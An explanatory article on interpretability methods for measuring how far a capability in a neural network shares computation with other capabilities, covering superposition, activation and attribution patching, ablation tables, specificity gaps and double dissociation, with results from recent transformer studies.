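# Measuring how entangled a capability is with the rest of a neural network

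## What it means for a capability to be entangled

A capability is something a neural network can do, as measured by its performance on a task, such as adding two numbers or answering in French. A capability is entangled with the rest of the network to the degree that it relies on the same internal computation as the network's other capabilities. The more it relies on this shared computation, the harder it is to remove or change without affecting the others.

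Entanglement arises because training, rather than an engineer, determines how a neural network is organized inside. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good, and a single weight may end up contributing to many different outputs. *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights* (2026) calls this weight entanglement. Changing one learned component may alter others, because the component has no set of weights that an engineer could change separately. A high degree of entanglement is not necessarily a defect, since sharing weights lets a network exploit structure that several tasks have in common.

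People measure entanglement to predict what an intervention will do. A developer may want to delete a model's knowledge of how to make a poison but keep its general chemistry, or to correct one outdated fact. A researcher may want to work out how a model adds without working out everything else it does. Both need to know whether the capability can be removed, changed or studied separately from the rest of the network.

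### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its layers then add to that vector one after another, and the final vector determines the prediction.

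*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, and it does no processing of its own. A layer reads from the stream by taking weighted combinations of its numbers as input, and writes to it by adding its output. This output stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so a part near the start of the network can feed parts near the end, whichever task they serve. The stream has hundreds of dimensions (numbers per token) in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

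Two kinds of parts read from and write to the stream. Attention heads move information between token positions. If the text is "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", a head at the last position can fetch "Mary" from the beginning. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks process each position separately. An MLP block consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number back to the stream.

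A unit is any part of the network that a measure counts or removes, and the number of units depends on which kind of part is chosen. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied five models with between 2.6 and 4 billion weights. These models have between 234 and 1,188 units if the units are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if they are neurons. An MLP block in the largest model, Qwen3 4B, has 9,728 neurons, so two tasks can both use the same block without sharing any neurons.

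The remaining kind of unit is the feature, a direction in the network's activations that often corresponds to a recognisable concept. With word vectors, for example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as though one direction represented gender. In language models, researchers look for features with auxiliary networks (sparse autoencoders and transcoders) that break an activation vector down into a few active directions from a large set.

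### Why one neuron serves several features

Few neurons in language models stand for just one feature. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in small networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

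Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate superposition by storing the amounts of red, green and blue in two numbers. Red points along (1, 0), green along (−1/2, √3/2) and blue along (−1/2, −√3/2), evenly spaced round a circle. Each colour is the sum of these vectors, scaled by the amounts. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) then both become the vector (1/3, 0). If no colour mixes more than two of the three, every colour gets a different vector. Sparsity similarly limits interference in a network, because most features are absent from most inputs, so features that share dimensions seldom interfere. A network can also represent many features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

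Removing one feature can damage others that are entangled with it. In the colour code, setting the first number to zero deletes red, but it also shrinks pure green from (−1/2, √3/2) to (0, √3/2). An equal mix of green and blue contains no red, yet its code changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 0), the code for black. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studied this kind of interference in a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and reconstructs them. It also found that a feature can partly survive after it disappears from the network's output. Restoring a single bias term (a constant that the network adds before its output threshold) brought part of the detection back, so a missing output is poor evidence that the feature has gone.

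When a network has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several unrelated features. Two tasks with no features in common can therefore use the same neuron, and far more easily the same attention head or MLP block.

### Four meanings of "entangled"

Two capabilities may be called entangled because they use the same units, have similar representations, or run the same computation, or because one needs the other's output. In practice, two capabilities can be entangled in one of these senses but not another, and a good deal of disagreement in the literature comes from confusing them.

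Shared units are the easiest form of entanglement to observe. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. These sets of neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Such overlap does not necessarily mean that the tasks use a common method, although some earlier work read it that way. Li and Subramani found that addition and school science questions share many of their heads and MLP blocks. In the model Llama-3.2-3B, one head shared by all six of their tasks sends 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the body of the prompt. A head like that appears in every task's set even if the tasks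 are unrelated.

A representation is the pattern of activations that an input produces at some point in the network, and two tasks or inputs have similar representations when those patterns resemble each other. Similar representations are only weak evidence of similar computation. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It reported both correctly, but the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations just before the output, and the hard one for around 5%. On a standard similarity measure, this network scored as very similar to one that computed only the easy property and very different from one that computed only the hard property.

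Two networks can compute the same function with different hidden representations, as *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows for two-layer linear networks. Such a network outputs W₂W₁x for an input x, and its hidden representation is W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves every output the same but can change the hidden representation almost without limit. In one of the paper's solutions, the hidden points trace the outline of an elephant. Conversely, networks with the same hidden representation can produce different outputs if W₂ differs. There is less freedom in networks that must tolerate noise in their weights, which have to adopt representations specific to the task. These results compare separate networks, but the same mismatch between representation and function can arise between two tasks in one network, because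 a similarity score is computed from the activations and leaves out what later layers do with them. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) concludes more generally that measures of representation and measures of function need not correlate.

Running the same computation means going through the same steps. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) consider the task of checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. A network could sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, …, 10, or it could look for duplicates by counting. They built 600 networks on six such recipes, all at least 96% accurate, so the answers alone hardly distinguish a network that sorts from one that counts. A network might also have to find the median of a list, and sort to do it. If it uses the same sorting steps to check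 lists, damage to those steps ruins both capabilities. If it checks lists by counting, damage can ruin one capability without affecting the other.

Entanglement is defined in terms of shared computation in this sense, so that is what a measure should target. Most measures observe one of the other three things and need a further argument to connect it to shared computation. This is difficult partly because, as Sun and Toneva point out, the field has no precise notion of a valid account of what a network computes. Their test compares the representations of many variants of each network, and it separated the recipes, with agreement averaging 0.43 among the sorting recipes and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Representations therefore carry information about computation, at least when the comparison covers whole families of networks that work the same way.

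A task can also depend on another task's output, which is a different relation because it runs in one direction. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz et al., 2026) broke ten visual tasks into steps and put the correct answers to earlier steps into the prompt. On the steps that required higher-level reasoning, average accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.72, which removed 54% of the errors. One of the tasks was putting images from several cameras in order, which depends on judging each camera's viewpoint. A model that lost the ability to judge viewpoint would also get the order wrong, but one that lost the ability to order images could still judge viewpoint. An experimenter who saw only the first kind of damage could wrongly conclude that the two abilities use the same parts of the network.

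An expected dependence can also be hard to detect. Han and colleagues suggest that early layers parse the language of a problem and pass the result to later reasoning. Yet when they ablated (disabled) the top neurons for language tasks, accuracy fell by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks in the other domains, possibly because their method picks neurons that respond to differences such as that between a singular and a plural subject, and a model can solve a reasoning problem despite a grammatical mistake. The method would miss neurons that parse both versions of a sentence in the same way.

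### A network of four units

A toy network illustrates how these cases differ. Task A is addition and task B is naming capital cities. Unit u1 processes the input for both tasks. Unit u2 is used only for A, and u3 only for B. Unit u4 is an idle copy of u2 that takes over if u2 fails.

| Units ablated | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| none | works | works |
| u1 | fails | fails |
| u2 | works, through u4 | works |
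| u3 | works | fails |
| u4 | works | works |
| u2 and u4 | fails | works |

In normal running, A uses the set {u1, u2} and B uses {u1, u3}. The common way to score the overlap of two sets is the Jaccard index, the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

The index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Here the intersection is {u1} and the union is {u1, u2, u3}, so the index is 1/3.

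Even for the same network, that number depends on which units are included in the sets. An experimenter who includes only units whose removal hurts performance will miss u2, compare {u1} with {u1, u3}, and get 1/2. One who knows about the backup will compare {u1, u2, u4} with {u1, u3} and get 1/4. One who excludes u1 because every task requires reading the input will get 0.

Ablating one unit at a time misleads in both directions. Removing u1 ruins both addition and geography, although the two tasks share an input pathway but no skill. Removing u2 harms neither task, although A uses it every time. A can still be removed on its own by ablating u2 and u4 together.

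Units like u4 exist in real models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) introduced its title as a name for cases in which disabling one attention layer makes another increase its effect. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, three attention heads contribute heavily to completing the sentence about Mary and John. The model's score for the right name exceeds its score for the wrong one by 2.57. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. The paper also proves that a perfectly dormant backup can receive the same score as an irrelevant unit under any method that scores units one at a time in the intact network.

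Compensating units in real networks may not be idle before ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that these units push against the main signal all along, and that ablation merely releases that push. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small behaved this way. If this pattern is general, a real unit like u4 would leave traces in the undamaged network, unlike the toy version.

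### The families of measures

Collateral loss is the drop in performance on other tasks when an experimenter ablates the units of one capability. Overlap scores, such as the Jaccard index, measure how many neurons or features two tasks share, after some method has selected the units for each task. Measures of representation similarity compare a network's activations on the same content in two or more languages. Sharing scores use estimates of how much each unit contributes to a given output to measure how much different tasks or languages rely on the same units. Tests of cross-lingual transfer change a model in one language, for example through unlearning, an edit to a single fact or safety training, and measure how much of the change carries over to other languages.

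## Choosing the units that belong to a capability

Ablation experiments and overlap scores both need a list of units for each capability. Researchers use the term localization for choosing this list. They call the result a circuit when they think the units and their connections together cause the behaviour. Different localization methods often produce different lists for the same capability.

### Contrasting activations

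The simplest method is to run the model on inputs that call for the capability and on control inputs that do not, then keep the neurons whose activations differ most. Neuroscientists use a similar contrast, known as a localizer, to find the language areas in a person's brain. According to Han and colleagues, AlKhamissi and colleagues used a localizer in 2025 to find neurons that language tasks depend on, but had mixed results with reasoning.

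A neuron can respond differently to two inputs without affecting the model's answer. In an example from Han and colleagues, a model reads "The keys on the table" or "The key on the table" and has to continue with "are" or "is". Many neurons respond differently to "keys" and "key", but only some influence the choice of verb. An experimenter has to intervene on the neurons to find the ones that do.

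### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a unit's activation on one prompt with its activation on another and records how the output changes. The two prompts form a minimal pair: a clean prompt and a corrupted one that is nearly the same but has a different answer, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". The experimenter first runs the corrupted prompt and stores every activation. The clean prompt then gives a baseline for some metric, for instance the model's score for 101 minus its score for 102. Finally, the experimenter runs the clean prompt again with one unit set to its stored value, and repeats this for every unit:

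effect of unit n = metric(clean prompt, n set to its corrupted value) − metric(clean prompt)

If the metric falls, the clean answer depended on something that the unit was carrying.

The choice of prompt pair limits which units this method can find, because a unit with the same activation on both prompts has an effect of zero. For science questions, Li and Subramani corrupt the prompt by reordering the answer options, which changes the right label but not the question. This probably favours units that track the position of the right answer over units involved in recalling the science. For addition, they substitute a different problem, whereas Han and colleagues change one of the numbers, so the two studies may identify different units for addition.

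Researchers judge faster methods against activation patching, but it requires a separate run of the model for every unit. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Chinchilla 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. On a 1,024-token prompt, it has 2.7 billion neurons to test if each neuron counts separately at each token.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. It relies on the gradient, which is the rate at which the metric changes as a unit's activation changes. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every unit, so two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough for each pair of prompts. The estimate is:

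estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient at the clean activation

A made-up neuron has an activation of 2.0 on "86 + 15 =" and 0.5 on "86 + 16 =". At the clean activation, the metric rises by 0.4 for each increase of 1 in the activation. Patching this neuron therefore has an estimated effect of (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.4 = −0.6 on the metric. Han and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so neurons that support the right answer get a positive score, here +0.6.

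This calculation assumes that the gradient stays at 0.4 from 2.0 down to 0.5. If the metric were instead 4.4a − a², where a is the activation, the gradient would still be 0.4 at a = 2 but would increase as a falls. The metric would be 4.8 at the clean activation and 1.95 at the corrupted one, so patching would lower it by 2.85, almost five times the estimate.

Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which attribution patching misses important units. The first occurs in attention heads, which divide a total weight of 1 among the tokens they read from. When nearly all the weight is on one token, a small change in the head's inputs barely changes the weights, so the gradient is close to zero, even though a large change could shift the weight to other tokens. They address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the later steps. The second occurs when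 a unit's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a unit raises the metric by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through later layers, its true effect is 0.2, but overestimating the indirect effect by a quarter gives a score of zero.

The estimate can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and true effects for the connections between units. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were about twice as large on average.

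Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the layers after the unit. They measured curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the unit's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by true effect on the sentence about Mary and John but 27th by attribution patching. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error on the five most important units ranged from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects.

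Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding half the curvature times the squared change in activation. The made-up neuron has a curvature of −2, so the correction is ½ × (−2) × 1.5² = −2.25, which brings the estimate to the true value of −2.85. They also recommend checking any unit whose correction is more than 0.3 times the size of its estimate. Here the ratio is 2.25/0.6 = 3.75. The correction is exact only because the example is quadratic. It reduced the error for most real models, but in Pythia-410M it raised the error on the Mary and John task from 22% to 47%, because the activations changed too much between the two prompts. Splitting the change into five smaller steps lowered the error to 18%.

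### EAP-IG and relevance patching

Li and Subramani used two refinements of attribution patching. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) comes from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, who used it to score connections. It also works for units. The method averages the gradient over m points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one:

score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ)/m

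where gₖ is the gradient at the kth point. Since two words have no midpoint, the method blends the vectors that represent them and runs the model on each blend. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. If the made-up neuron's activation moves evenly with the blend, it passes through 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0, where the gradients are 2.8, 2.2, 1.6, 1.0 and 0.4. Their average is 1.6, so the score is −1.5 × 1.6 = −2.4, much closer to the true −2.85 than −0.6 was.

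Hanna and colleagues judged EAP-IG by faithfulness, meaning whether the model still behaved as before when they corrupted everything outside the circuit. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as those from plain attribution patching. Both overlapped heavily with circuits that researchers had found by direct intervention, so a circuit can be mostly right and still omit something the behavior depends on.

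Relevance patching (*RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the difference in activation but replaces the gradient. It passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among each layer's inputs under rules designed to preserve the total. The rules treat attention weights as constants. For an activation function, they use the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. If a function has levelled off at an output of 1 for an input of 4, its slope is 0 but the ratio is 0.25, so the unit still gets some credit.

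RelP takes about as much compute as attribution patching and can be far more accurate. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, on the Mary and John task, its scores had a correlation of 0.956 with those from activation patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. But because RelP treats attention weights as constants, it gives a score of zero to any unit that affects the answer only by changing where a later head attends.

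### Searching for a whole set

An experimenter can also look for a set of units without scoring each one separately. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, ablate random groups of attention heads and measure the model's accuracy each time. They then fit a regression that predicts accuracy from which heads were ablated, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. The heads with the most negative coefficients form the set. This method requires neither gradients nor minimal pairs, and it takes up to 50 times fewer evaluations than ablating heads one by one. It assumes that the effects of the important heads roughly add up. This is a poor assumption when backup heads compensate for ablated ones, as they do in GPT-2 small.

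Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, find the set by training. Their target is a single fact in a single format, such as the capital of France as an open question. They give every head and neuron a switch, called a binary mask, and leave the model's weights alone while training adjusts the switches to minimize a loss:

L = L_necessity + L_sufficiency + L_specificity + β · L_sparsity

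The necessity term is low if turning off the chosen units reduces the probability of "Paris" to chance, which is 0 for an open question and 0.25 for one with four options. To test sufficiency, the experimenters replace "France" in the prompt with a placeholder such as "xx" and copy in the chosen units' activations from the original prompt. The sufficiency term is low if this restores the original probability of "Paris". The specificity term penalizes side effects on other facts in the same format and on the same fact in other formats. The sparsity term, with a weight β of 10, keeps the set small.

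The specificity term steers training away from units that other tasks need, so the selected units will tend to look less entangled in later measurements than the capability as a whole. Elhelo and colleagues also prevented each mask from using units that earlier masks for the same fact had selected, although the masks were almost disjoint even without this rule. Their experiment can show that a separable set exists, but, as they acknowledge, the model may also use other units for the same fact.

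### From single inputs to a whole task

Patching methods produce scores for one pair of prompts at a time, and a task has many. Li and Subramani turn the scores into one set with two cut-offs. For each input they keep the top K% of units, and the task's set then contains every unit that appears in at least P% of those lists:

S = {units in the top K% for at least P% of the inputs}

Suppose a network has ten units, K is 30%, and the top three units for four inputs are {a, b, c}, {a, b, d}, {a, c, e} and {a, b, f}. Unit a appears in all four lists, b in three and c in two. The set for the task is {a, b, c} if P is 50%, {a, b} if P is 75%, and {a} if P is 100%.

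The main results use 1,000 inputs per task, with K at 10% and P at 50%. Under EAP-IG, the task's set covered a median of 88.6% of the heads and MLP blocks on a single input's list, but only 3.9% of the neurons. A set of recurring neurons therefore leaves out most of the neurons that scored highly on a typical input.

Choosing only the units that recur across inputs can leave out the units that determine the model's answer. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found 256 features that recurred across sentences like the one about Mary and John. Ablating them left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each sentence's own top features made the right name far less probable. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary from one sentence to the next.

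Han and colleagues instead add up each neuron's scores over all inputs. They keep the top 0.1% of neurons with positive scores, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. This rule can include a neuron with very high scores on only a few inputs, which a strict recurrence rule would exclude. Requiring a positive total also excludes neurons that make the right answer less likely overall. Hanna and colleagues rank connections by absolute score, so their set can include connections that make the right answer less likely as well as ones that make it more likely.

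### How much the choice of method matters

Li and Subramani applied EAP-IG and RelP to the same models and tasks. On a single input, the two methods' rankings of heads and MLP blocks had an average correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order. The sets for whole tasks also differed, as the average Jaccard indices show:

| Sets compared | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, EAP-IG and RelP | 0.23 | 0.16 |
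| Two different tasks, both EAP-IG | 0.56 | near 0 for most pairs |

For heads and MLP blocks, changing the method altered the set of selected units more than changing the task did. If a researcher located addition with EAP-IG and science questions with RelP, a low overlap between the two sets might be due mostly to the difference in methods. The same problem affects comparisons between studies that used different methods. For neurons, the choice of task matters more.

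The high overlap between tasks arises partly because EAP-IG tends to rank MLP blocks above heads. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks. For an addition problem, the top 10% of units under EAP-IG contains 23.7 MLP blocks and 0.3 heads on average. If two tasks each select 24 of the 26 blocks, they must share at least 22, so their Jaccard index is at least 22/26, or about 0.85, whatever the tasks are. RelP's sets for the same model are 39% to 81% heads, depending on the task, and overlap less between tasks.

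The comparison does not show which method is better. The evidence that RelP closely matches activation patching comes from a single task, and Hanna and colleagues tested the faithfulness of EAP-IG only in GPT-2 small. Li and Subramani also took the gradients for RelP at the corrupted prompt and those for EAP-IG along the path between the prompts, which may account for some of the disagreement.

Activation patching could help settle it, since both methods try to approximate its results. Kramár and colleagues recommend patching the top-scoring units to remove false positives, then patching random groups of the remaining units to estimate how much the scores missed. An experimenter could even test every head and MLP block. With 1,000 inputs, this would take 234,000 patched runs in Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 240 million to test every neuron.

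## Collateral loss when a capability's units are removed

After listing the units for each capability, an experimenter can ablate the units on one list at a time and test every capability after each ablation. If ablating the units for addition also harms translation, the drop in translation performance is collateral loss.

### The ablation table

The results fit in a table with a row for each set of ablated units and a column for each task tested. The cells in this made-up example give the drop in accuracy, in percentage points:

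| Units ablated | Addition | Capitals | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition's | 60 | 5 | 10 |
| Capitals' | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Translation's | 20 | 25 | 70 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows how much each task's score drops when its own units are ablated. A small drop there means the ablation failed to remove the capability, perhaps because the list of units was wrong or because other units took over. The other cells show collateral loss. The table need not be symmetric. Here, ablating translation's units lowers the addition score by 20 points, while ablating addition's units lowers the translation score by only 10.

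Each row shows how widely the damage from removing one set of units spreads. If losses are high across a row, the units may be used for many tasks, or the set may be too large. Each column shows which sets a task depends on. If losses are high down a column, the task may be so fragile that almost any damage ruins performance on it.

### Allowing for general damage

Ablating many units can harm a task even if none of them has anything to do with it. Li and Subramani therefore compare each set with a capacity-matched random control, which is a random selection of the same number and types of units from the rest of the network. They define the necessity of a set S for its task as:

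necessity = (accuracy without the control − accuracy without S) / accuracy of the intact model

If a model scores 80% when intact, 70% without the control and 30% without S, the necessity of S is (70 − 30)/80 = 0.5.

A random control matters most in small models. In late versions of OLMo-2-1B, ablating the heads and MLP blocks selected for a multiple-choice task lowered accuracy from 93–98% to about 29%. Ablating a random control lowered it to 38–63%, so general damage accounted for much of the loss.

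A matched control is impossible when a set takes up most of the units of one type. In Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG's set for addition contains 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, which leaves two for a control that should have 24. Necessity scores for such sets are therefore hard to interpret.

Necessity compares a task's units with random ones. The specificity gap compares them with the units of other tasks:

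gap(A) = loss on A from ablating A's units − mean loss on A from ablating other tasks' units

In the made-up table, the gap is 60 − (10 + 20)/2 = 45 points for addition, 35 for capitals and 55 for translation. Each gap uses numbers from only one column, so a task does not get a large gap just for being fragile. A gap near zero means a task depends about as much on other tasks' units as on its own.

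Because the gap is a difference, it doesn't show how large the collateral loss is. A task that loses 60 points when its own units are ablated and 30 when other tasks' units are ablated has the same gap as one that loses 30 and 0. The gap also depends on which tasks are in the table. If subtraction were added to the example and ablating its units lowered addition's score by 60 points, addition's mean loss from other tasks' units would rise to 30 and its gap would fall from 45 to 30, even though the network hadn't changed.

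### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long drawn similar inferences from brain damage. They call it a dissociation when a patient does much better on one task than on another. This is weak evidence that the brain handles the two tasks separately, since the second task may just be harder. A double dissociation adds another patient with the opposite pattern.

*Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes two patients with different reading problems. KT could read every regular word and every invented word in a test but only 47% of irregular words. WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. A natural explanation is that the brain uses one system to look up whole words and another to apply pronunciation rules, and that each patient had damage to a different one.

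Some double dissociations have a simpler explanation. Suppose patient A scores 80% on task 1 and 60% on task 2, while patient B scores 20% and 40%. A does better on task 1 than on task 2, and B does the reverse, but B could have lost more of a single resource that both tasks rely on. This explanation fails if each patient outscores the other on one task, because the patient who lost more of the resource should be worse at both.

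The same reasoning applies to the ablation table. If two tasks both have positive specificity gaps when compared with each other, each is harmed more by a different ablation. Differing amounts of damage to one shared resource cannot explain this pattern.

Even this stronger pattern does not require separate modules. A 1995 study by Plaut used a network that read 40 words by converting spelling to meaning and meaning to sound, with clean-up units that helped it settle on the right meaning. As Bullinaria recounts, removing connections from the spelling units mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired the reading of concrete words.

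Both groups of connections handled both kinds of word. Concrete words had more features of meaning in this network, so they relied more on the clean-up units, while abstract words relied more on the direct path from spelling. *Commentary on Thomas* points out that researchers using standard neuropsychological reasoning would have inferred separate modules for abstract and concrete words.

Bullinaria replies that the two damaged locations did play different roles, so the disagreement is mostly about what to call a module. In his simulations with Nick Chater, random damage spread across large networks produced only single dissociations, with regular items outlasting irregular ones. Small networks showed double dissociations, but these disappeared as the networks grew. In a network with few neurons, one connection's contribution to an output could be larger than the sum of all contributions,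 so losing that connection could shift performance in any direction.

Double dissociations can also arise by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network that appeared to show them despite having only one route from input to output. These cases came from the tails of a bell curve, since if enough networks are damaged, a few will do unusually badly on one task and a few on the other. Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a generally reliable way to reveal cognitive structure, and that each case must be judged on its merits.

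The result of an ablation experiment is less likely to be due to chance if the experimenter chooses the units on some questions and measures the damage on others, and more likely if the experimenter searches for whichever set of units produces the dissociation. In either case, a double dissociation shows that two capabilities do not depend on all the same units to the same degree. They may still share a great deal, as abstract and concrete words did in Plaut's network.

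### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani made ablation tables for five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the sentence about Mary and John, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard. They set the ablated activations to zero and tested the models on 200 new questions per task. The average specificity gaps, in percentage points, were:

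| Units | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Ablating a task's own heads and MLP blocks lowered its performance about as much as ablating another task's, but with neurons, ablating its own lowered performance far more. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros left this contrast in place, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and blocks, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

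The two small gaps in the top row have different causes. EAP-IG's sets of heads and blocks had an average necessity of 0.56, so ablating them did serious damage, but to nearly every task. RelP's sets had an average necessity of only 0.11, so ablating them did little more damage than ablating random units. RelP's average gap came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

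Overlap between the sets explains much of the contrast between the rows. If two tasks have identical sets, ablating either set is the same intervention, so neither task can lose more from ablating its own set than from ablating the other's. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG selected identical heads and blocks for the logic task and the Mary and John task, and the Jaccard index for any two tasks was at least 0.62. For neurons, the index was at most 0.19 in every model, except between the two sets of science questions, where it ranged from 0.35 to 0.56.

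The sets of neurons also differed greatly in size, but this does not fully explain the larger gap for neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG selected 173 neurons for the hard science questions and 6,874 for the colour questions. Ablating the 173 neurons removed more than half of the model's accuracy on the hard science questions, while ablating the other tasks' sets, which averaged about 2,600 neurons, removed less than a third.

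Across the four tasks in Gemma 2 2B that depended on their own neurons, ablating another task's neurons still removed a considerable share of the original accuracy, 26% to 31% on average. Some of this may be general damage rather than shared computation. The sets of neurons also become less specific as they grow. When the researchers kept the top 30% of neurons for each input instead of the top 10%, the average gaps fell to 18.1 points for EAP-IG and 14.8 for RelP.

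The Mary and John task was an exception. It had no positive gap because ablating the neurons selected for it left its accuracy unchanged. This reflects a failure to find neurons the task needs, so it isn't evidence that the task is entangled with the others.

### The units that every task shares

Li and Subramani tested whether ablating heads and blocks that belong to only one task mainly harms that task. For each pair of tasks, they separately ablated the units common to both and the units exclusive to each, counting only units that appeared on the list for every input. Ablating the shared units did the most damage on every task except addition. For most tasks, ablating the exclusive units harmed other tasks at least as much as their own, but ablating addition's exclusive units removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

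In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 units appeared in all six EAP-IG sets: 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks and 3 of its 672 attention heads. One head mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text. Another sends 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, a larger share than in 99.9% of the model's heads. It puts 34% of its attention on the digits in an addition problem and 47% on the names in the Mary and John task, so it seems to retrieve relevant material whatever the task. The third head divides its attention between the start marker and the body of the prompt.

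These heads seem to be general-purpose, but most of the shared core consists of MLP blocks, whose roles are less clear. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks may store knowledge or turn tokens into more useful representations. Two tasks may also use different neurons within the same block.

This ambiguity limits what we can conclude about entanglement from a small gap at the level of heads and blocks. Deleting whole blocks will probably damage other capabilities. But entanglement means shared computation, and the neuron results from the same models suggest that much of the computation inside a shared block differs between tasks.

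Li and Subramani found that sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B were no more specific to a task than neurons, although features might be expected to separate tasks better because a neuron can respond to several unrelated features. The average specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and blocks. The feature sets were about a tenth of the size of the neuron sets, with an average of 226 features against 2,242 neurons.

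The autoencoders missed 6% to 53% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer. The researchers left this remainder in place during the ablations, so any part of a capability that it carried would have survived. The experiment covers only one model, and no model in the study has more than 4 billion weights. None of the tasks requires a long answer or multi-step reasoning.

### One fact in several formats

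Elhelo and colleagues ablated much smaller capabilities, each consisting of one fact in one question format. A model might have to name the capital of France in answer to an open question, fill in a blank, choose from four options, pick the wrong answer out of two, or judge a statement true or false. In a two-step format, it might have to name the capital of the country that contains a certain landmark. If the model looked up the fact in one place for all these formats, removing it from one format should remove it from the others.

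The trained masks removed facts from single formats. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, ablating a fact's units for one format reduced accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. In the larger Gemma-2-27B, accuracy on the targeted fact and format fell by 10% to 93%, and the other accuracies changed by at most 2%.

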